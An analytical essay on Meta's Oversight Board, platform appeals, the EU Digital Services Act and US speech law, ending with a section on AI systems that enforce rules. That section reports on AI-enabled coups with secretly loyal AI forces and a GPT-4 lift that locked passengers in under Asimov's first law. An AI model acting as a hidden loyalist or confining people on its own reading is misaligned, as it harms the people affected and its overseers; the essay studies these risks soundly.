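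The Oversight Board's authority to do this is debatable. States wrote human rights law to bind states, and the Board admits that applying it to a private company "involves a degree of interpretation and imagination".

Meta must carry out a ruling within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. It must reply publicly to a recommendation within 60 days but can reject it. The reasoning behind a ruling has less force than the order itself. Under the charter, earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" for later panels, but Meta promises only that the Board's decisions will inform how it refines its policies.

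A ruling can also apply to identical posts in a "parallel context". Meta looks for these copies and acts on them if it decides that it has the technical and operational capacity. A match bank makes copies easy to find, and Meta used one for the Al-Shifa video. But matching can't determine whether the context is parallel, and the bylaws don't require Meta to report how many copies it changed. The duty to act on copies doesn't extend to a differently worded post that raises the same question.

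A ruling therefore usually fails the second condition of the test for policymaking by interpretation, because it governs one post and its copies rather than a class of posts. It becomes policy if Meta changes its guidance, training labels or software to match, but often Meta doesn't make the change, or the change doesn't work. The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* reports that the Board, in deciding the case about the Brazilian post on older lesbian couples, complained of Meta's "repeated errors" in applying the exception for empowering uses of slurs.

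The Board's remedies are also rather blunt. NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta* describes two videos that users in India and Brazil posted to draw attention to sexual harassment on buses. Meta removed both, then restored them behind warning screens after the Board took an interest. But Meta stopped recommending the restored videos, which defeats much of the purpose of an awareness campaign. The Board could only ask Meta to separate the warning screen from the loss of recommendations. It also noted that Meta's internal guidance seemed to require removing some depictions of harassment even when the user was condemning it.

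### Two phrases and a missing penalty

During the 2022 protests in Iran, people posted the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" about Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader. The words can mean "death to Khamenei", and Meta treated them as a threat. The Board argued that protesters were using them as political rhetoric, to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta accepted this reading in the context of the protests and allowed the slogan. It has since begun a wider review of calls for death that people make as banter, in music or figuratively.

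The Board reports that Instagram posts with the slogan rose by 29% after the change, "measured across the same pages, groups and accounts". The increase therefore didn't come only from new accounts. But the Board gives no dates or number of posts, and events in Iran could have led the same people to post the slogan more often. It's also unclear what the Board counted on Instagram, since pages and groups are Facebook features. If posts with another anti-government slogan that Meta never removed also rose by 29%, the new reading would explain little of the increase.

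Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", affected many more posts. Meta removed posts that used it near the name of anyone it had designated as dangerous, because it assumed the word was always praise. It told the Board that this word led to more removals under the Community Standards than any other. The Board rejected Meta's assumption in a 2024 advisory opinion, because people use "shaheed" in many cultural contexts and not always as praise. It recommended leaving such posts up unless they contained signals of violence or praised the person in some other way, and Meta adopted most of its advice.

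Like the contractors in the hypothetical case of the news report, Meta had decided what a whole class of posts meant by choosing one reading of a word. But Meta chose knowingly, so the policy was its own, and it could still reject the Board's reading.

The Board's data team measured the effect with the Meta Content Library, a tool for researching public posts. It counted posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views. The daily number was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. If the 31,498 posts the team collected cover both periods in full, the daily number rose from roughly 72 to roughly 86.

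Other events between those periods or during the later one could also have raised the count. Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in late September 2024 and Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, in October, and their supporters presumably used the word more often as a result. In January 2025, Meta began requiring higher confidence before its software removed posts. A change in what Meta recommends could also push more posts past 50,000 views. The increase is consistent with the Board's advice having worked, but it is impossible to tell from the count how many of the 14 or so extra posts a day resulted from that advice. The count also leaves out people with small audiences, who probably wrote most of the posts that Meta used to remove.

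The Board's members don't always agree on a default reading. In 2024, they considered three posts containing "From the river to the sea", a pro-Palestinian slogan that critics understand as a call to destroy Israel. JNS's *'From the River to the Sea'* reports that the majority found several possible meanings and opposed using the phrase even to trigger review. A minority wanted Meta to presume, after the 7 October attacks, that the phrase glorified Hamas unless there were clear signs to the contrary. The choice of presumption decides the outcome for a post with no other context.

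The Board refused to fill a gap in Meta's rules when it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension. Facebook had suspended his accounts indefinitely the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and then asked the Board to review the decision. The Board ruled in May that Facebook had been justified in suspending him, but that its rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. Under those rules, Facebook could remove posts, suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently.

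The Board told Facebook to pick one of these penalties within six months, though it could have picked one itself. It said the company was trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a penalty without standards and then sending the case to the Board. In June, Facebook set the suspension at two years and published new penalties for public figures during civil unrest.

The Board made the kind of choice Hart described when it interpreted "marg bar Khamenei", but it thought inventing a penalty was Facebook's job. This division of labour is defensible because the penalty would become a model for penalising other politicians. But it also meant that the Board returned the most prominent decision in its history to the company that had asked for help with it.

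### Who decides whether Meta has complied

The Oversight Board reports that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. The *2024 Annual Report* puts the figure at 74%, but includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. By August 2025, the Board's data team had sorted the recommendations as follows.

| Status | Recommendations |
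|---|---|
| Implemented, as published information shows | 60 |
| Partly implemented, as published information shows | 47 |
| Progress reported | 89 |
| Implemented or already being done according to Meta, without published proof | 47 |
| Declined, including after a feasibility assessment | 46 |
| Omitted or reframed by Meta | 26 |

Published information shows full implementation for about 19% of the 317 recommendations and partial implementation for another 15%. (The top four rows add up to 77%, slightly more than the 74% given in the same report.) Some of the 89 in progress will presumably move into these two categories, since the number that Meta had demonstrably implemented in full rose by 15 in a year. Still, a reader who sees "implemented 75%" would probably not guess that full or partial implementation has been shown for only about a third.

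Meta publishes its own assessments of how it has carried out the Board's recommendations. It had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The report's appendix lists one recommendation as "complete" even though Meta did not fully meet the Board's criteria for it. The Board had recommended giving researchers who used CrowdTangle, a discontinued tool for tracking posts, access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. It would consider this done when Meta supplied a list of the former users and showed that at least 75% of them had got access in time. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, but described improvements to its application process.

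After the Trump case, the Board had also asked for figures on account restrictions by region and country. Meta marked that request complete too, pointing to reports that cover only EU countries. In both cases, Meta described its commitment as "implementing in part", so "complete" means Meta has finished working on the recommendation, not that it has done what the Board asked.

Some of the Board's recommendations have helped more people than a ruling on any single post could have. Since 2024, Meta has told users which policy a removed post allegedly broke. Since early 2025, many first-time offenders have been able to avoid a strike by completing a short lesson about the rules, and nearly 3 million people started one in the first three months.

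Meta's response on AI labels was more mixed, as it adopted the Board's remedy but kept control over when to use it. In May 2024, following the Board's decision on an altered video of President Biden, Meta began labelling AI-generated content instead of relying on removal. During 29 days that October, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. But Mansour reported that after the Haifa case, Meta declined to write the separate rule on AI-generated content that the Board wanted. Neither deepfake in the September 2026 cases had carried a label.

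The Board also can't stop Meta from rewriting a rule while a case is pending. In August 2024, the Board took up two videos that misgendered transgender people, and Meta loosened its hate speech rule the following January. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes* describes the decision that followed. The Board agreed with leaving the videos up and said the new text had not influenced its decision. It asked Meta to assess how the changes could harm LGBTQ people and to delete the word "transgenderism" from the rule, but it had no power to restore the old text. Legislatures can also overturn a court's reading of a statute, but they are seldom the party whose decision the court was reviewing, as Meta was here.

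Even when Meta asks for advice, it doesn't have to follow it. In March 2026, the Board advised Meta on expanding Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts. The Board recommended that Meta exclude, or take great care with, countries that have repressive governments, armed conflicts or approaching elections (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). Meta told the Board it had only limited data from the American trial.

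### The first ruling on a disabled account

Users have long complained to the Board about bans, but the appeals process covers only posts. That leaves out much of Meta's enforcement, since the company terminates accounts by the million. In June 2026, as part of a pilot, the Board published its first decision on a permanently disabled account, listed in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* as "Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures".

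Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza* reports that Meta referred the case to the Board and that it concerned an Instagram account with 70,000 followers. The account's owner had threatened a journalist and posted pictures of her with a bullseye over her face, according to Arab News' *Meta ‘supreme court’ calls for clear rules on account bans*. Reporting the posts in the usual way had not been enough, so the journalist had to use contacts inside Meta to get someone to review them, according to SMEX.

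The Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta's penalty system. On Facebook, repeated strikes can lead to increasingly long suspensions before a permanent ban, but Instagram has no equivalent. Meta can stop recommending an Instagram account or restrict its livestreaming, but livestreaming requires at least 1,000 followers, so that restriction doesn't affect many users. The Board wanted temporary suspensions on Instagram too, five years after it had told Facebook to choose a defined penalty for Trump.

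Meta also considers undefined factors such as "user behavior and recent activity" when it decides on a ban. Two reviewers, or two models, could weigh the same record differently and both follow the rule. The Board therefore asked for a framework to guide permanent bans. It also recommended that Meta let users explain themselves in writing when they appeal, and that it tell users when AI was involved in penalising their account.

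These recommendations aren't binding either. Before the pilot, Board co-chair Paolo Carozza said it was too soon to know whether users would ever be able to appeal suspensions to the Board, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*. That depends largely on Meta, which can amend the bylaws on user appeals if it consults the Board and the trust's managers consent.

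### Size, money and legitimacy

Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, thinks moderation on Meta's platforms has worsened since the Board began. In Legit.ng's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work*, he says effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, with the power to change how the platforms work. The Board replies that its recommendations have effects far beyond the case that prompted them, and that even one that Meta refuses can bring a problem to public attention. It concedes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

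The Board's limited access to information is a particular weakness, because Meta controls most of the evidence. Under the bylaws, Meta can decline a request for information if it decides the Board doesn't reasonably need the information, or for technical, legal or privacy reasons. When no case is before it, the Board can do little more than speak publicly, as it did in an October statement on Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

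By May 2026, Meta had given the Board more than $280 million. That comes to around $1.4 million per ruling, though the money also paid for making recommendations and tracking them. The Board points out that Meta can't withdraw money already in the trust or have members dismissed over their decisions. These safeguards protect members who rule against Meta, but they don't oblige Meta to keep funding the Board.

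In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028 and had already cut funding significantly. A month later, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced money to keep the Board running through 2028. Reuters put the new amount at $13 million. In 2024, Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years. According to Tolomia, the Board would also like to advise AI companies, but that would require changes to its governing documents that Meta hasn't moved forward with.

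None of this shows that members have softened a ruling, and their criticism of the January 2025 changes suggests that they are willing to annoy Meta. But the Board is negotiating its survival with the company it reviews, so it has a reason to avoid recommendations that Meta would find intolerable. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such caution, because it would appear only in the cases and recommendations that the Board left out.

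Another objection is that nobody elected the Board. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the Board's decisions look like court rulings but have force only as long as Meta agrees, and that no state gave it a mandate to apply human rights law. The Board answers that its members come from around the world, that it publishes its reasons and that it has received more than 11,000 public comments. These are good reasons to prefer its decisions to ones made privately by Meta employees, who are also unelected, but users still can't replace the Board's members or overrule them.

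### Single posts or the whole system

Scholars disagree about what the Board is for. According to *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future*, some want it to give individual users redress, while others want it to reduce the company's harm to human rights more broadly. The best-known argument against relying on individual redress is law professor Evelyn Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022).

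Douek argued that regulators and scholars wrongly picture moderation as something like a court, in which officials apply rules to one post after another and appeals correct their mistakes. The more important choices come earlier, when a company sets thresholds, assigns reviewers to languages or decides what its software should look for. More appeals give users more procedure but do not change those choices. Douek wanted regulators to examine the choices directly, for example by requiring companies to publish plans for their moderation systems and submit to audits.

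Klonick replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that Douek had attacked a straw man, because earlier researchers had already described moderation as a system. If so, one can study the system and still think a person whose post was removed deserves an answer.

The October 2023 thresholds support parts of both positions. The Board examined them publicly because it had taken up two videos from the war, so a review of individual posts exposed a choice that affected a whole region. But restoring the videos did not change the thresholds. Similarly, the case about neo-Nazi symbols revealed Meta's broader private definition of a "reference", but the Board could only recommend that Meta publish it.

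Douek's argument is hardest to answer on how often Meta gets things wrong. The Board can't estimate an error rate from 65 decisions on cases it chose for their importance. If its staff drew 400 appeals at random and judged them quickly, they could estimate the share of wrong decisions among appealed posts to within about five percentage points. They would also learn how many of those decisions depended on an ambiguous rule.

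The Board would still need individual cases to explain the numbers. In the Colombian cartoon case, a sample might have shown one wrongful removal among hundreds of unrelated posts without revealing the match bank that caused it.

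## Do appeals and the law hold anyone to account for a machine's reading?

The Oversight Board issued 65 decisions in 2024. In February of that year, according to the Board, Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rule. Almost every dispute about how Meta applied a rule therefore ends inside the company.

### Appeals inside the platform

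On the Board's advice, Meta lets people who appeal a hate speech removal choose a reason from a list. Eight in ten of those who appealed that February chose one. Of these, one in three chose "it was a joke" (about 1.9 million appeals), and one in five said they had meant to raise awareness (about 1.1 million).

Meta can learn something from these answers about the speaker's intention, which is often unclear from the post and which several exceptions depend on. The answers are weak evidence, since anyone can pick the one that best helps their case. Meta can also believe that a post was a joke and still find that it broke the rule. The Board didn't report how many of these users won.

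Results are available for the EU. The table uses figures for January to June 2025 from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The last column is approximate because some posts were restored after complaints made in an earlier period.

| Rule | Share of removals by automation | Complaints | Posts restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
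| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 71% | 86,075 | 41% |
| Spam | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |

Users won appeals much more often under the nudity rule, where software made nearly all the removals, than under the rules on bullying and threats, where people made most of them. Perhaps the software makes more mistakes that a second look can catch. But whoever decides a hate speech appeal presumably works from the same enforcement guidance as the first reviewer. A user who thinks the guidance misreads the published rule will lose both times, and neither decision will be a mistake by Meta's standards. An internal appeal can't easily change how Meta interprets a rule, though it can correct decisions that depart from that interpretation.

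People who want a post taken down do worse. Facebook users in the EU filed 1.94 million complaints about posts that Meta had left up after a report, and Meta removed 190,252 posts as a result, about one for every ten complaints.

Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For Facebook posts it was higher in every EU language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 10.7% in English and 24.7% in Maltese. The combined figure is probably lower because it includes the huge number of terminated accounts, few of which Meta restores. Meta warns that not every restored post was removed in error and that it doesn't reverse every error. The rate may be lower in Slovenian than in Maltese because the software works better in Slovenian, or because Slovenian speakers appeal less.

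### Does a person see the appeal?

Meta doesn't publish the share of appeals that a person decides. The median complaint took 0.9 hours, and human reviewers could work that fast. In six months, Facebook received about 8 million complaints about removed posts, terminated accounts and reported posts, or 44,000 a day. At the thousand items a day that some reviewers have described, 44 people could handle each day's complaints. Meta could truthfully say that a person had looked at every complaint even if the person had spent ten seconds on it.

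Some appeals never reached a person. Software rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa video based on the classifier's score, and Meta automatically closed the appeal over the fake video of the health campaigner. According to press reports, people still generally handled appeals in June 2026, and Meta has promised that people will keep making the final decision on disabled accounts.

The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* mentions more than 750 public comments on that case. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that many commenters thought software had decided even their appeals. They had no way to check. The Board asked platforms to prioritise human review for borderline cases, but did not ask for a person to review every appeal.

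Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, describes them all as account takedowns by Meta. Infobae, relaying a description of the group's report, says 514 of the incidents were on Meta's platforms and that the full 657 spanned 44 countries. Infobae's version is more specific and probably right.

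Either number is well above the 210 incidents the group counted in 2025. It counted 81 in 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations' accounts*. But the group can count only what it hears about, and people probably report more incidents to it as it becomes better known. The figures also don't show that AI made the decisions or that the decisions were wrong. The figures on appeals are more useful. Of 296 cases in which someone reported appealing, only 98 had a documented reply, and it is unclear whether a person wrote any of those replies.

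### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates this process in three articles. Article 17 requires a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, to give the user specific reasons. The platform must name the rule, explain why the post breaks it and state whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision. (Deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, such as spam, is exempt.)

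Article 20 gives users, including people who reported a post, at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must have qualified staff supervise its decisions on complaints and may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means."

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind either side. Users can still go to court.

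The duty to explain is harder to meet with a classifier, because a notice based on its score can name the rule but can't explain why the post breaks it. A language model can write that explanation, but the explanation may not give the real reason for the decision. The duty to disclose automation depends on platforms labelling their decisions honestly and consistently, and Facebook's entries in the EU's public database don't match Meta's own reports.

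Rejecting a complaint without any human involvement seems to be a clear violation of Article 20. It is less clear whether a platform complies if a language model drafts each decision and an employee either approves fifty a minute or checks one in a hundred. In the first case, the employee takes part in every decision but gives each one little thought. In the second, the employee thinks carefully about the decisions they check, but checks very few. The article's term "supervision" might describe either arrangement, while "not solely" fits the first better. Regulators and courts will have to settle how much the employee must do.

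The law also mostly leaves the rules to the companies. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms rather than laws against illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). When users appeal inside a platform, the company reviews its own decision under rules it wrote. Users have appealed 165 million decisions this way since the Act took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them.

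In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals did not appear to let users explain themselves or supply evidence, RTÉ reports. Choosing a reason from a list, such as "it was a joke", was presumably not enough. The Commission made Meta's promises to fix this binding on 30 November 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta must add a text box and let users attach up to three files within four months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

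A text box would help the newspaper that lost its report on the terrorist group, because the editor could explain that the paper was quoting. But it would help only if a reviewer or a language model read the explanation when deciding the appeal, since a classifier that scores the post a second time will not use it.

### Whether users accept the decision

Letting people explain themselves in an appeal may not make them feel better treated. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several designs for appealing an automated decision in an online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made participants see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. The written appeals disputed the decision itself, but some also objected to automation or to moderating such content at all, and a better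 appeal form can't do much about those objections.

Users don't always reject moderation by machines. In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), Molina and Sundar told each of 676 participants that AI, people or both had classified a post. Participants trusted AI about as much as people, and trusted it more when they could give it feedback. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision affected their view more than who had made it.

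All three experiments predate moderation by today's language models. If the last result still holds, a platform could make its moderation more popular by adopting the readings most users prefer. That would not help people who use a word in a way the majority doesn't understand.

### An outside reader in Dublin

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the bodies certified under Article 21. It began with a one-off grant of €15 million from the Oversight Board's trust, so its start-up money came indirectly from Meta. It also reviews decisions by TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its staff assess whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, with reference to human rights.

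Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average. It saw the content in only 2,907 of those cases, and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them (59%). The rate was 52% when the platform had removed a post and 63% when it had left one up, rising to 70% if users had reported the post left up as hate speech.

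In the other 7,378 cases the platform didn't send the content, so the Centre decided in the user's favour by default. Counting these defaults as reversals gives an overturn rate of 88%, but most of those reversals come from cases that nobody examined.

Whether the Centre can see the disputed content depends on the type of dispute. It can view a post that is still up through its link, but only the platform can supply a post it has removed, and in about two-thirds of those decisions it didn't. Suspended accounts were the worst category, with more than 5,000 eligible disputes but fewer than 150 in which the Centre got the content and made a reviewed decision. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. Outside review therefore works worst for removals and bans, where the platform has already taken the evidence out of public view.

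### Why 59% is not an error rate

People are more likely to dispute a decision if they think the platform was wrong, so the share of disputed decisions that the Centre overturns can be much higher than the platform's error rate. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 20,000 of them, or 2%, wrong. If people take one in 200 of the wrong decisions and one in 14,000 of the correct ones to the Centre, it receives 100 disputes about wrong decisions and 70 about correct ones. If it then judges every case correctly, it overturns 100 of the 170, or 59%.

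The same 59% would fit an error rate of 20% under other assumptions. So Meta's estimate that about one in eleven of its actions on Facebook is a mistake could be right, even though the Centre overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed. The two figures describe different sets of decisions, and the Centre's covers only 341 removals in a year.

Three groups that campaign against hate or monitor it, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, also shaped the results. They brought more than 1,000 of the disputes, over a third of everything the Centre reviewed and nearly half of the disputes about posts left up. The Centre sided with them 68% of the time. Their work is valuable, particularly in languages where platforms have few reviewers (the Centre agreed with the Slovak group in 84% of cases), but the 63% figure depends heavily on which posts these groups looked for.

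The results by rule say more than the totals.

| Rule | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave a post up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 45% of 77 | 70% of 1,433 |
| Restricted goods and services | 65% of 100 | 0% of 19 |
| Violence and crime | 60% of 20 | 75% of 183 |
| Harassment and bullying | 43% of 40 | 37% of 79 |

The Centre usually wanted the post taken down in disputes about hate speech, whichever side had complained, but left up or restored in disputes about restricted goods. Selection could explain some of this, and 19 cases are very few. Still, the platforms seem to enforce their hate speech rules more narrowly than the Centre reads them, and their rules on restricted goods more broadly.

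Some of those reversals corrected clear errors. In March 2026, after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, the non-profit Vigilia Tech reported hundreds of racist posts on Instagram. Many compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rule explicitly forbids. By the time of its report, the Centre had reviewed 20 of the disputes and overturned Meta in all of them. For less obvious posts, a reversal may only mean that a second careful reader chose the other permissible reading. The Centre gives one verdict per case and doesn't report how often the rule would have supported both readings.

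Winning doesn't guarantee a result either, because the Centre can publicly disagree with a platform's reading of its rules but can't replace that reading, even for a single post. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, then restored it in March 2026 after the Centre intervened. But the Centre has made more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' disputes and knows of only a handful that a platform carried out. In the other cases the platforms refused or didn't answer.

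### Whose choice a removal is

Users in the United States generally have no federal right to reasons or an appeal, and courts usually dismiss lawsuits over removed posts under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The main dispute is instead whether a state may restrict what platforms remove. The answer depends partly on whether a removal is the platform's own expression.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Texas and Florida that required large platforms to explain removals to users. The Texas law also barred platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that when Facebook uses its Community Standards to decide what appears in its main feed, it makes its own expressive choices, which the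 First Amendment protects.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but questioned whether this holds when AI is used to judge what to remove. If people at a platform decide to remove posts supporting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, she thought the First Amendment protects that, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting with no person involved, because it carries out their choice. She left open what happens if the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and simply ask it to remove hateful content. If a language model is used to determine what is hateful, she asked, has any human being with First Amendment rights chosen to exclude a point of view? Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, raised a similar doubt because even the people who build such models may not know why the models produce the decisions they do.

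Barrett's question closely resembles the authorship condition in the test for policymaking by interpretation. Real systems mostly fall between her two examples. A match bank repeats a decision that someone made about a particular picture. A classifier reproduces a pattern in many reviewers' decisions that perhaps nobody chose. A language model with a long policy in its prompt carries out the drafters' choices where the text is clear and supplies its own where it isn't. Her second example, a model given the word "hateful" and no definition, is close to Fasching and Lelkes's experiment, in which seven systems gave very different answers.

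A platform could reply that it expresses itself by choosing the model, much as a newspaper's owner speaks through the editor they hire. This is plausible if the company tested the model, saw how it handled doubtful posts and kept it for that reason. It is less plausible for a reading that nobody at the company knows about. An editor, unlike the model, is also a person with free speech rights, so even if the owner never reads the paper, someone entitled to make the choice has made it.

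A company that calls a batch of removals a malfunction when users complain will have trouble calling the same batch its editorial judgment in court. It can defend some of the removals as editorial judgment and disown the rest as errors, but only if it can tell which are which.

Claiming the output as its own speech can also expose a company to liability. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. Section 230 therefore did not protect the company from a lawsuit over a dangerous video it had recommended to a ten-year-old girl, who died. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida drew on Barrett's opinion and declined, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Neither case concerned removals, but they show that courts have differed on whether to treat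 a machine's output as speech.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), which concerned California's limits on personalised feeds for children, another appeals court thought that whether a feed is expressive depends on facts about its algorithm. If courts treat removals the same way, a platform that wants First Amendment protection for a model's decisions may have to show what policy text the model received and who knew how the model was deciding cases the text didn't settle.

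## What does moderation show about other AI systems that enforce rules?

Other automated enforcers might impose harsher penalties than the loss of a post. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, consider government use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Such agents might start prosecutions, decide who gets benefits, operate military drones or give orders to soldiers and police.

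O'Keefe et al. want these agents to obey the law even when their bosses tell them to break it. They call an agent without that constraint an "AI henchman". It follows the law only when breaking it would hurt its boss more than help. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described a similar "bad man", who cares about the law only to predict the penalties. There will always be people like that, but O'Keefe et al. point out that "bad AI agents are not similarly inevitable", because designers choose how an agent behaves.

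They worry particularly about coups. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse. Law-following AI agents would also refuse, unlike AI henchmen. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly warns that AI systems loyal to one person could replace these people, and that such loyalties could be hard to detect. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that automated security forces must be able to reject illegal orders, as human soldiers are obliged to.

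If these arguments are right, an AI bound only by rules could be a safer enforcer than a person, since nobody can bribe or frighten it. But O'Keefe et al. don't think obedience to law is always enough, and they expect agents to need some ethical reasoning even to work out what the law requires.

### Who decides which order is illegal?

Shulman also describes the main difficulty, which is that an AI army that refuses illegal orders would still have to decide whose orders were illegal. In several Latin American constitutional crises, the president and congress opposed each other, the supreme court backed one of them or was divided, and the army then picked a side. Shulman therefore wants rival factions to audit AI armies jointly and a large majority to approve the principles they follow.

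Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that even a clear principle can leave open which facts matter or how much weight it has against another principle, so someone has to interpret it. If people labelling training data often have to do this, they hold much of the real power.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who helped design moderation oversight at Meta, directs the objection at Anthropic, which publishes a "constitution" describing how its model Claude should behave. The essay praises the document but argues that it is not a constitution, because "Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow."

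O'Keefe et al. leave the question of how an AI should reason about its legal duties to future research. Experiments on how models interpret written principles suggest that the question is hard.

### Five models read the same principles

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 operated a lift and was told to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm through inaction. Passengers had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then asked for the lobby, GPT-4 concluded that it should lock them in the lift to keep them safe, which followed the first law on a reading that few people would have chosen.

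For their main experiment, He and colleagues took 56 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. Anthropic had used a model to judge which of two replies better followed such a principle, then trained on those judgments. One model's interpretation of a principle can therefore influence the next model, much as reviewers' habits influence a classifier trained on their decisions.

Five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) judged whether chatbot replies from 1,000 real conversations complied with each of 56 principles. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, one about recognising equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, the models disagreed on more than 85% of the conversations.

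The 85% figure is close to what independent guessing would produce, since five coin tosses give a mix of heads and tails 94% of the time. Disagreement on half of the conversations is less dramatic, because five models would produce it if each independently departed from the usual answer about 13% of the time.

He and his colleagues probably added some of this ambiguity when they reworded the principles. For instance, one original principle was to choose whichever of two replies better supported freedom. The reworded version requires every reply to support freedom, and it is unclear whether a reply about a spreadsheet formula does that.

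### Borrowing tools from the law

Courts read statutes using conventions called canons, and agencies can replace vague rules with more precise ones. He et al. tried both approaches.

First, they told the five models to use one of 12 reading strategies based on canons. One strategy was to keep narrowly to the rule's words, and another was to read the rule broadly in light of its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, models that received no strategy disagreed the most, or nearly the most. Naming a strategy therefore usually reduced disagreement, although for some rules only a few of the strategies did.

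But the narrow and broad strategies also sometimes led the same model to opposite judgments about the same reply. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though not for every rule. Whoever picks the strategy therefore decides some cases without editing the rule, as a company does when it picks a threshold.

Second, they had a small model reword five ambiguous rules until 12 simulated interpreters agreed more often. The interpreters were a single Qwen model using the 12 strategies in turn. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy,

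*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of interpreters who think the reply complies. Entropy is 0 when all 12 agree, 1 when they split six to six and about 0.41 when they split eleven to one. The table gives averages over 5,000 conversations that played no part in the rewording.

| Subject of the rule | Change in wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
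| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" became "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "respect" became "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" became a ban on content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
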